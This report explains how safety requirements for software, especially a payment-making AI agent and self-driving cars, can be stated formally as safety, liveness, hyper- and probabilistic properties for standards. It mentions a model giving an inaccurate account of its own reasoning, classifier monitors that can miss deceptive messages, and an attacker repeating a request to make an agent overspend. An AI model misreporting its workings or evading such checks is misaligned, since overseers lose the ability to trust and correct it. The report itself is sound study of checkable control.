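# Control-property standards: which safety properties of software can be stated and checked formally

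## Background: executions, specifications and standards

Formal methods are a branch of computer science in which engineers describe a program and its requirements in the same mathematical language, then check by proof or exhaustive search whether the program meets them. Chip designers use these methods routinely. Technical standards, the documents in which manufacturers, buyers and regulators agree on product requirements, are mostly written in prose. A control-property standard would state what a system must never do, or must always be able to do, precisely enough to check formally, and would leave the design to the builder. For a lift, one clause might require that the doors never open onto an empty shaft, and the manufacturer would choose whether to keep them shut with a mechanical interlock or software.

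The phrase "control property" has no settled definition. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026), a paper on restricting AI agents while they run, uses it for four features of a design, such as running the control in a separate process from the agent. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, lists five properties of a controllable system. Some concern behaviour, such as halting on a stop signal, and others concern machinery, such as logging relevant events for later inspection. In this report, a control property is a requirement on a system's behaviour that is precise enough to check and applies to any implementation.

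A control property is narrower than control in the sense of people supervising machines. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed writing on management and AI and found that many writers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They propose using "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. Control, they say, requires either predefined limits or a person who judges in real time what to allow. A control property is a predefined limit, such as a spending limit that holds even when nobody is there to approve each payment. It can mention a person, such as the one who presses a stop button, but it does not cover whether that person is attentive or well informed.

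### States, events and traces

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of general-purpose AI, mentions an existing agent that can automate online purchases. In the example used here, an agent makes payments for a user who has set a total limit of 100 euros. It can do three things: request a payment, settle a payment it has requested, and send email.

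A state is a snapshot of everything that matters about the system at one moment: here, how much money the agent has paid out and which requests are still waiting. An event is something that happens, such as a request or an email. A trace is the sequence of states and events in one run. A short one might look like this:

| Event | Total settled afterwards | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 euros | none |
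| request 30 euros for a bookshop | 0 euros | bookshop, 30 |
| settle the bookshop payment | 30 euros | none |
| request 45 euros for a hotel | 30 euros | hotel, 45 |
| send an email to the hotel | 30 euros | hotel, 45 |

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025), a textbook on programs with several parts running at once, describes an execution using only a sequence of states, each of which assigns a value to every variable. Other formalisms also label each step with the name of an action, which helps when a requirement concerns what happened, as with the email. Lamport's sequences carry no clock times. A microsecond or a day may pass between one state and the next, so the sequences cannot express a deadline on their own. They are also infinite by convention. If a program halts, its last state repeats forever, so the same mathematics covers programs that should finish and programs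 that should not, like a bank's server.

The modeller chooses what counts as one step, and that choice can change the result of a check. Suppose that settling a payment takes money from the account and also updates the agent's record of the total. If the model treats both as a single step, the record is right in every state. If the real program does them one after the other, the record is briefly out of date after the money has gone, and a second payment that goes through at that moment will pass a check against the old total. Lamport observes that the division into steps makes no difference to the result of a program that does one thing at a time, but it can make a big difference with concurrent programs.

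### Specifications and what they assume

A specification formally states the properties a system must have. Lamport uses the term "behavioural property" for a condition that a single execution either meets or fails, and counts a program as correct when every possible execution meets the properties its designers want. For the payment agent, let *s*(*n*) be the total settled in state *n*. Then "*s*(*n*) ≤ 100 for every *n*" is a behavioural property, and anyone with the trace above can confirm that the trace satisfies it. Computer scientists sort properties into formal classes, and a property's class limits how it can be checked.

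Writing the specification is often the hard part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine software, physical parts and trained models, treats it as a persistent bottleneck because proof, testing and checks during operation all need a stated property. The information needed to write one is scattered across regulations, engineering documents, incident reports and unwritten expectations, and parts of it conflict. The agenda proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, which consistency checks, empirical evidence and human reviewers must then confirm. It warns against treating this work as simply translating text into logic.

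No program works in every possible world, so a specification also needs environment assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the system that the guarantee depends on. The payment agent can respect its limit only if the bank takes the amount in the settled request and takes it only once. If the bank's software sometimes retries a transfer that has already gone through, the user can lose more than 100 euros even when the agent's arithmetic is correct. Lamport counts unanticipated behaviour of the environment as a serious source of errors in concurrent programs. Part of the reason is that the environment usually includes other people's software, and the only description of that software apart from its code is likely to be imprecise prose. He advises assuming as little as possible about the environment and stating the remaining assumptions explicitly.

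A formal check takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. It returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a trace that breaks the property.

### Testing, proving and monitoring

Lamport's opening example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, which is simple enough to show how a proof differs from a test. The method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 12 and 16, the trace is (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4), and 4 is the right answer. Testing a thousand pairs shows only whether the method works for those pairs.

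A proof can instead be based on a single subtraction step. Any number that divides both members of the pair also divides their difference, and any number that divides the difference and the smaller member also divides the larger. Subtraction therefore leaves the greatest common divisor of the pair unchanged. It has the same value in every state, and when the two numbers become equal, they are equal to it. This holds for every starting pair, including those nobody tests. A separate argument shows that the program stops. Both numbers stay positive and their sum falls with every subtraction, so the subtractions cannot go on forever.

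Lamport would be happy with a program that does the right thing 99.99% of the times he runs it. He grants that extensive testing can ensure this for many programs, but it cannot for most concurrent ones. Their parts can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and testers see only a tiny fraction of them. A program that has run correctly for years can start to fail often after a small change in the hardware or the operating system. Engineers therefore also use model checkers, which explore every execution of a small instance of a design, such as one with three processes where the real system has thousands. Engineers must judge whether the small instance is representative.

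*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes a monitor as a program that takes in the sequence of events from a running system and returns a verdict on whether the current execution satisfies a property. The monitor can treat the system as a black box, so no model of its internals is needed. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) points out that monitoring explores only part of what a system could do, so its overall guarantees are weaker than those of model checking, and that it can handle only some of the properties a model checker can. However, *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) notes that monitoring can yield very detailed information about the behaviour of the real system. Authors disagree on whether a monitor only observes or may also intervene. In this report, a runtime monitor may block or correct actions as well as report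 on them.

A tester would give the payment agent a few thousand shopping tasks and find that the total stayed under 100 euros each time, but might miss a task that breaks the limit. A proof would show that no sequence of events in the modelled payment program takes the total past 100 euros, but even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed program if that program differs from the model. A monitor keeps a running total of actual payments during the current run, and raises an alarm or refuses the next payment if it would exceed the limit. It works only if it receives a record of every payment, and it doesn't show what will happen in later runs.

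### Learned components

So far the system has been ordinary code, in which a programmer chose every rule. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data. The usual kind is a neural network, in which numbers pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output is wrong, until errors become rare. The model's behaviour then "reflects the data or experience", as ISO's *Machine learning (ML)* puts it. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the training objective, but they have to discover afterwards, if they can, how the finished network gets from input to output.

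Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Nobody had programmed this method, and when asked how it got the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. The paper also reports that tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work and captured only a fraction of the computation.

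Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians largely because they cannot specify the task beforehand, a problem Salay and Czarnecki (2018) raise in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Yet ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, assumes that the safety requirements of each component are complete. Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set is a finite list of examples. Training can also introduce behaviours that the specification never contained, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), and engineers then have to find them, assess their safety and accept or reject them.

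A learned component is usually one part of a larger product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The payment agent is also a system. Its language model decides what to buy and whom to email, and ordinary code stores the total and communicates with the bank.

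### Standards and assessors

Electropedia's *standard* (2013) uses the international standards bodies' definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition does not make standards binding. European Union law explicitly defines a standard as a technical specification with which "compliance is not compulsory" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024).

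Standards get their force from contracts, certification and law. A hospital buying infusion pumps can require a standard in the purchase contract, and a supplier who departs from it is then in breach. A certification body can examine a product against a standard and issue a certificate that customers or insurers insist on. Laws can also refer to standards. In the EU, the European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a "harmonised" standard in support of a particular law, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The maker may show compliance in another way, but must do so without the help of that presumption. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not fully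 satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover, and the Commission decides what to do.

Much of this is unfinished for AI. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and was amended in 2026. It applies in part, and is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Manheim and Homewood worry that the Act leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful human oversight is. Outsiders have trouble following that work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the responsible organisations develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

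An assessor decides whether a product conforms to a standard. The assessor may be the maker's own staff, the customer or an independent firm. For each clause, the assessor asks for evidence (test reports, design documents, logs, sometimes a proof) and records whether it meets the clause. The evidence needed depends on whether the clause requires a behaviour or prescribes a technique, but in both cases the assessor needs to know what would count as a failure. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a product meets the clause "The system shall be safe", because it doesn't define a failure. If the evidence is a proof, the assessor must also confirm that the theorem matches the clause and that the proof's assumptions about the environment are true where the customer will use the product.

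Suppose, then, that an assessor receives a draft standard for payment agents with four clauses, in words that a user might choose:

1. The agent never spends more than 100 euros in total.
2. The agent never pays anyone the user has not approved.
3. The agent always stops when the user tells it to.
4. The agent buys only what the user would want.

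## Which requirements count as safety properties

An assessor could not check all four draft clauses equally well, even though they look equally strict because each contains a word like "never", "always" or "only". If the agent breaks clause 1, its log contains a line where the total passes 100 euros. But clause 3 sets no deadline for stopping. If the user tells the agent to stop on Monday and it is still shopping on Friday, the log doesn't yet prove a breach, because the agent might stop on Saturday.

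### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides correctness requirements into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Safety generalises the older question of whether a program meant to run once and finish can stop with a wrong answer, and liveness generalises the question of whether it stops at all. In the proof about Euclid's method, the argument about common divisors establishes safety, and the argument about the shrinking sum establishes liveness.

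Lamport made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely the ones that comply. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. For a property *P*:

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
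- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that is in *P*.

Clause 1 is a safety property. Suppose the agent in the earlier example settles the 45-euro hotel payment and then a 40-euro train ticket, bringing the total to 115 euros. The trace up to that point is a bad prefix, meaning nothing that happens later can make it comply. Even a refund can't, because the clause uses the word "never". If the drafters want a refund to cure the breach, they need a different clause, such as "any overspend is eventually refunded", which is a liveness property.

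The technical sense of "safety" has little to do with harm. For example, "The agent's emails never contain a semicolon" is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock, in which the parts of a program all wait for one another, although it sounds like a requirement to make progress. A system can often meet safety properties without doing anything useful. Lamport, in *Liveness*, gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters that section satisfies the rule trivially. Likewise, a payment agent that refuses every task meets clauses 1 and 2.

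### Splitting a mixed requirement

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. An agent can violate "The agent buys the book and never spends more than 100 euros in total" at an identifiable moment, by overspending, or without any such moment, by putting off the purchase forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that any trace property can be split into two parts, one a safety property and the other a liveness property, so that a trace complies with the original exactly when it complies with both parts.

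Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the idea can be explained without it. For any property *P*, the safety part, *S*, contains every trace that could, at each moment, still be continued in a way that puts it in *P*. *S* contains all of *P*, but it can also contain traces that stay recoverable at every moment and never comply, like that of an agent that always has enough money for the book and never buys it. The liveness part, *L*, contains all possible traces except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. A trace in both *S* and *L* must therefore be in *P*.

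It remains to show that *L* is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace has a continuation in *L*. If a finite trace has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, it has passed the point of no return, so all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*, since *L* leaves out only traces in *S*.

The safety part of a requirement can contain rules that nobody wrote down. Suppose the book costs 30 euros and payments are final. An agent that has spent 80 euros on other things is still within its 100-euro limit, but it can no longer buy the book without exceeding it. The safety part therefore includes a cap of 70 euros on other purchases until the agent has bought the book.

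Two liveness properties can combine into a requirement that is not a liveness property. For example, "the agent eventually stops for good" and "the agent always acts again later" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Gordon Plotkin, who proposed the topological view, was unhappy with the definition of liveness for this reason. Drafters of a standard therefore have reason to classify its clauses together as well as individually.

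### Invariants and recorded history

An invariant is a condition on the state that is true in every reachable state. In Lamport's 1977 example, one process fills a buffer with room for *b* messages and another empties it. If *n* is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. Clause 1 has the same form, since any single state shows whether the total is above 100 euros.

Clause 2, about unapproved payees, is a safety property but not yet an invariant, because a state in which the agent has paid the bookshop 30 euros looks the same whether the user approved the bookshop beforehand, afterwards or never. To state the clause as an invariant, the state must also include a list of everyone the agent has paid and a list of everyone the user has approved so far. The invariant is that every name on the first list is also on the second. If an approval comes too late, the invariant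 is false in the state just after the payment.

This version fails if users can withdraw approvals, because a withdrawal would make an earlier, proper payment look like a breach. The state then needs a true-or-false variable that starts as true and becomes permanently false if the agent pays someone without an approval in force. The invariant is that this variable is true.

Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial on Lamport's specification language, gives an example of a requirement that is violated even though no single state is bad. The requirement is that at least one of two servers must never go down. Both servers are online at first, then only the second, then both again, then only the first. Every state has a server online, but by the fourth state each server has been down once, which violates the requirement. If the specification also records the set of servers that have never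 gone down, the requirement becomes an invariant that this set is not empty.

Lamport asserted in 1977 that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) says this became obvious once safety was rigorously defined. In the extreme case, the state stores the whole trace so far, and the invariant is that the stored trace is not a bad prefix. Engineers call these extra variables history variables. Once a requirement is an invariant, it can be proved one step at a time, as in the proof for Euclid's method.

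### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, and it has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents based on language models, according to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. Two operators do most of the work. □, read "always", means that a condition is true now and at every later moment. ◇, read "eventually", means that it is true now or at some later moment. Many authors write G and F instead. With an arrow for "if ... then", the first three clauses become:

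- □ (*total* ≤ 100)
- □ (*pay*(*x*) → *approved*(*x*)), for every payee *x*
- □ (*stop* → ◇ *halted*)

Writing the formulas reveals ambiguities in the prose requirements. The third formula allows an agent to halt for one step after the stop signal and then carry on. If the user means "stop and stay stopped", the formula should be □ (*stop* → ◇□ *halted*), which means that after a stop signal the agent eventually halts for good.

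A third operator, "until", expresses order. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues use it in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* to say that an aircraft must not reach waypoint B until it has reached waypoint A. The standard form of the operator also requires that the awaited event eventually happens, so "no payment until approval" would oblige the user to approve something eventually, which the drafters probably don't want.

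Temporal logic normally describes infinite traces, but an agent's task often ends, so Dantas and colleagues use a variant for finite traces. In that variant, a run violates an "eventually" requirement if it ends without the promised event. An assessor can therefore find breaches of a liveness clause in logs of runs that have really ended, but can never establish such a breach for an agent that keeps running.

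### Secrets and pairs of runs

Suppose the user adds a fifth clause, "The agent never reveals my private information." While booking a hotel, the agent sends an email asking for a room under 80 euros. The email doesn't mention the user's bank balance, but if the agent would have written "under 300 euros" for a richer user with the same request, the hotel can infer something about the balance from the number. The assessor can't detect this from one trace and has to compare it with the trace the agent would have produced for the same request with a different balance.

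*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such requirements their name. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on the whole set of traces the system can produce. The standard example is noninterference. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) defines it as the requirement that any two executions with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs, even if their confidential inputs differ.

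An example from Clarkson and Schneider shows why no trace property can express secrecy. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. If an engineer replaces this system with one that always outputs the secret bit, every trace of the new system was already a possible trace of the old one. Any trace property that held before therefore still holds, but the new system leaks the secret every time. So an update that only removes possible behaviours can break secrecy, even though it can never break a spending limit.

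A few finite traces are enough to refute some hyperproperties. For example, two finite traces with the same public inputs and different public outputs show that a deterministic program has a leak. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safety if every violation can be shown with at most *k* finite traces. They prove that an engineer can check such a requirement as an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side.

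Systems with several possible behaviours for the same input need a weaker requirement. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) describes one called generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two traces, a third combines the public events of one with the secret inputs of the other. No finite collection of observed runs can refute this, because the missing third trace might appear in a later run. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express such comparisons, since its formulas refer to one path at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore added phrases such as "for all pairs of paths" in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*.

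A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. The comparison therefore has to be between the probabilities of outputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a probabilistic version of noninterference for programs that call language models.

Another approach is to label data, as *Flowsh* (2026) does for agents that use a command line. The software labels each input as public or secret, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call before it runs. The clause becomes "no outgoing message contains data labeled secret", a safety property that a single trace can violate. This is stricter than noninterference, because a label stays on a result even if the secret made no difference to it. Labels can also list permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read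 another, then only Bob and Cara may read anything derived from both.

### Requirements that allow rare failures

"Violations occur in at most one run in a million" is a probabilistic property. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for such properties. The formula P≥0.999999 [□ (*total* ≤ 100)] means that a run stays within the limit with probability at least 0.999999. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives an example with a time limit, the property that no failure occurs within ten steps with probability at least 90%.

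No single run can violate a requirement that limits how often an agent overspends. Even ten overspends in the first hundred runs are logically possible under a limit of one in a million, though they would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Checking the requirement takes either a model that assigns probabilities to what the agent and its environment do, or a sample of runs and a confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent runs without a violation, because a true rate of exactly one in a million would still give a 5% chance of seeing none. The runs must also resemble real use. An attacker who finds one request that makes the agent overspend can send it repeatedly, so a rate measured on ordinary users may not predict how often the agent overspends under attack.

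A system that includes a language model can have safety properties that hold every time, because ordinary code can refuse every payment over the limit, whatever the model proposes. Dantas and colleagues write that safety is a matter of probability for agents based on language models, which is a fair description of what the model will propose but not of every property of the whole system.

### Hard cases

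**"Stops when told"** is a liveness property as written, but adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the agent is still active more than two seconds after the signal, the trace up to that moment is a bad prefix. Schirmer and colleagues quote a similar rule for an experimental NASA aircraft, which must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. The drafters need to include a clock in the state. They also need to define "active", because the language model may still be generating text after the payment software has frozen. A usable version would be "From two seconds after a stop signal until the user restarts the agent, it sends no payment request, settlement or email."

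People often ask for a similar-sounding requirement, that the agent *can* always be stopped. This means that from every point some trace leads to a halt, which is a property of the whole set of traces and therefore a hyperproperty. Lamport doubts that such statements are useful. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, he asks what good it is to know that a q might appear on the screen after someone types it. It seems enough to prove that no q appears unless someone types one, and that a typed q eventually appears. Similarly, the user can always press a stop button, so the standard should specify what happens after it is pressed.

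"Every payment gets a receipt" also changes from a liveness property to a safety property when the drafters add a deadline, such as 24 hours. They could instead require that the agent make no further payment until the last receipt has arrived. This rule needs no clock, but it doesn't ensure that a receipt ever comes. If the shop issues the receipts, the agent's builder can promise them only under an assumption about the shop.

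Published specifications often omit deadlines. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives 30 properties in temporal logic for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It labels some "fairness" or "completeness", but by Alpern and Schneider's definition half of the 30 are liveness properties with no deadline. One requires that every user request eventually gets a response, so a system would comply however long it took to answer.

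**"Never deceives"** has the form of a safety property, □ ¬*deceptive*(*m*) for every message *m*, where ¬ means "not", but there is no agreed test for *deceptive*. Whether a message deceives may depend on whether it is true, what the sender had reason to think and what the reader will conclude from it, and a message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Drafters can choose a substitute, such as "never quotes a price that differs from the shop's listed price" or "never sends a message that a given classifier flags as deceptive". Both are safety properties, but the second rules out only the messages the classifier flags, and the classifier can miss deceptive messages or flag honest ones.

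**"Buys only what the user would want"** is not a trace property. In the model used by *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' plans and actions, a trace records each tool call, its arguments and its result. Two users could type the same request and receive the same blue coat, with identical traces, though only one of them wanted it. The requirement is met for one user and violated for the other, so no set of traces can separate the two cases.

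The drafters can record the user's wishes in the trace by having the user confirm each item and price before payment. This makes clause 4 a safety property much like clause 2, but changes its meaning, since people sometimes confirm things they have misread. In Allegrini and colleagues' model, by contrast, a component containing a language model interprets the user's request, and later steps work from that interpretation. Passing a check against it would show that the agent did what the system understood the user to mean.

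The table classifies eleven requirements in the words a user might choose.

| Requirement | Class as worded | What to add so that it is checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Never spends more than 100 euros in total | Safety (an invariant) | A running total that covers every payment |
| Never pays anyone the user has not approved | Safety (an invariant once the state records history) | A record of approvals and withdrawals |
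| Sends nothing over the network after reading a private file | Safety (an invariant once the state records history) | A record of whether the agent has read such a file |
| Always stops when told | Liveness | A deadline, a clock and a list of actions that count as activity |
| Every payment gets a receipt | Liveness | A deadline, and an assumption about whoever issues the receipt |
| Can always be stopped | Hyperproperty (possibility) | A rule for what must happen after a stop signal, and by when |
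| Never reveals private information | Hyperproperty (noninterference) | A division of data into public and secret, then comparison of runs or labels on data |
| Responds within one second on average over all runs | Hyperproperty | A limit on each response, which makes it a stricter safety property |
| Overspends in at most one run in a million | Probabilistic | Probabilities for the agent and its environment, or a large sample and a confidence level |
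| Never deceives | None until "deceives" has a definition | An agreed test that applies to recorded messages |
| Buys only what the user would want | Not a trace property | The user's recorded confirmation of each item and price |

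## Writing a requirement as a property instead of a design

"Never spends more than 100 euros" is a safety property, and drafters can write a clause to guard against overspending in two ways. A property requirement states a behaviour and leaves the design open: "The total of the agent's settled payments never exceeds 100 euros." A design requirement prescribes a technique, component or process: "A second language model shall review every payment before the agent settles it."

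An agent can meet the design requirement and still overspend, because the reviewing model may approve a payment it should have refused. An agent with no reviewer and a prepaid card holding 100 euros can't overspend, but it breaks the design requirement. The design requirement is easier to assess, though, because the assessor only has to confirm that the reviewer exists and runs. To assess the property requirement, the assessor needs some way of knowing what all the payments add up to.

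Regulators have long faced a similar choice. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop of US officials and researchers on "performance standards", which specify an outcome and let each firm decide how to reach it. A property requirement is a performance standard precise enough to check formally, and many performance standards are looser than that. In one workshop example, a railway must keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tighter version requires the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. Two inspectors would agree on whether a railway meets the tighter rule, but a tall, dry tree four feet away would comply and could still burn.

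The workshop's participants saw performance and design standards as two ends of a spectrum. A performance rule for one pump in a factory may leave the firm almost no choice, even if it names no technique. Similarly, "The payment software shall update its running total within a millisecond" describes a behaviour but presupposes a running total, which the prepaid card doesn't need.

### The parts of a checkable clause

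In robotics, at least, builders often don't write requirements that can be checked. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years. Most of the systems had design documents with no testable safety specification, according to *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues. The team replays the messages from a normal run with some values changed, then looks for crashes and violated invariants.

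Of the mature systems, only a platform for unmanned ground vehicles came with a concrete safety specification. The team found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only because a program was checking invariants. For four open-source robots, the testers had to work out invariants from the documentation, and they found 9 of 34 bugs only through invariant checking. The specification may explain part of the difference, but the systems also differ in other ways, and the team counted bugs differently in the two groups. In another robot, the testers found that the arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers didn't fix the bug, and it later destroyed the tool at the end of the arm.

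A checkable clause needs a scope, a list of observable events, assumptions about the environment, a predicate (the condition that must hold), a response to violations, and a description of the evidence the assessor will accept.

If a spending limit of 100 euros applies to each run, an agent that restarts every morning can spend 100 euros a day. If it applies to each copy of the agent, two copies can spend 200 euros. The clause should therefore cover every payment made under one authorisation from the user, across all runs and copies.

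An assessor or a monitor must be able to observe the events that a requirement mentions. They can observe "the agent settles a payment of 45 euros", because the bank has a record of it, but not "the agent decides to buy a ticket". The drafters also have to choose which charges count towards a spending limit. A hotel bill of 98 euros with a card fee of 3 euros exceeds a limit of 100 euros only if fees count.

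One environment assumption, from the earlier example, is that the bank takes each settled amount exactly once. Another is that nobody else can pay with the agent's credentials. The clause should make someone responsible for confirming each assumption. Otherwise the builder and the bank can blame each other for a loss.

Even a simple predicate can be wrong. Zizyte and colleagues found several robots that exceeded their speed limits after receiving a negative speed or "NaN", which represents an undefined number. They suspect naively written checks were the cause. A check that rejects only speeds above the limit will accept minus 50, and it will also accept NaN, because NaN never counts as greater than the limit. One drone stayed within the limit in each of two directions, but its actual speed exceeded it. A robot moving at 4 metres per second both north and east is travelling at almost 5.7.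 A payment clause has similar gaps if it allows negative amounts or counts each bank card separately.

The response covers cases where the predicate becomes false anyway, perhaps because an assumption failed. It is an additional requirement and needs its own deadline.

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, points out that performance-based rules also differ in how an assessor determines performance and in who has to prove compliance. A clause that is too specific about evidence can reintroduce a design requirement. Coglianese and Nash describe this risk for nuclear plants, where a rule may set only an overall level of safety but require the operator to demonstrate it with a prescribed modelling method. If the only evidence allowed under the payment clause were a proof about payment software, the clause would exclude the prepaid card.

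The 100-euro limit might then read as follows, with amounts in cents:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | All payments under one authorisation from the user, by every run and copy of the agent |
| Observable events | The agent settles a payment of *x*, where *x* is a positive whole number that includes fees and currency conversion |
| Environment assumptions | The bank takes *x* exactly once per settlement, and nobody else can pay with the agent's credentials; the builder confirms both with the bank |
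| Predicate | □ (*total* ≤ 10,000), where *total* is the sum of every *x* settled so far, and refunds do not reduce it |
| Response to a violation | The agent settles nothing further, and the user receives a warning within 60 seconds |
| Accepted evidence | A machine-checked proof about the payment software, or the bank's confirmation that the account holds 100 euros and has no overdraft; in both cases, a monthly comparison of the agent's log with the bank statement |

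### A safe following distance

Environment assumptions matter even more in a rule for self-driving cars. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua therefore propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model with rules meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

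Its simplest rule is about following another car in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating until it does. It then brakes, but perhaps only at a guaranteed minimum rate. The gap is safe if the cars still haven't touched when both have stopped:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

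Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, ρ the response time, *a* the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* its minimum braking afterwards and *B* the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

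| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 62.6 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 68.2 m |

RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes unsafe. The car may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse. The gap is safe when the car first sets off, and a collision can't happen until the gap has become unsafe. The definition of a safe gap guarantees that the required response then keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or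 the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning applies to the next stretch of driving.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. If the front car braked at 10 m/s², a rear car that left 43.2 metres and then responded as weakly as the rule permits would need another 5 metres to avoid a collision. Regulators could choose a very large value for *B*, but then each car would have to treat the one in front as if it were stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another.

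The engineering association IEEE (2022) covers part of this in its standard IEEE 2846-2022, which lists a minimum set of assumptions that developers of automated driving systems must consider in their safety models. The standard doesn't require RSS or any other particular model. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) explain in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* that the only assumption listed for a car following another is a limit on how hard the leader brakes. If a third car is behind, the developer must also consider how hard it might accelerate and how weakly it might brake. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment that year added further scenarios and road users.

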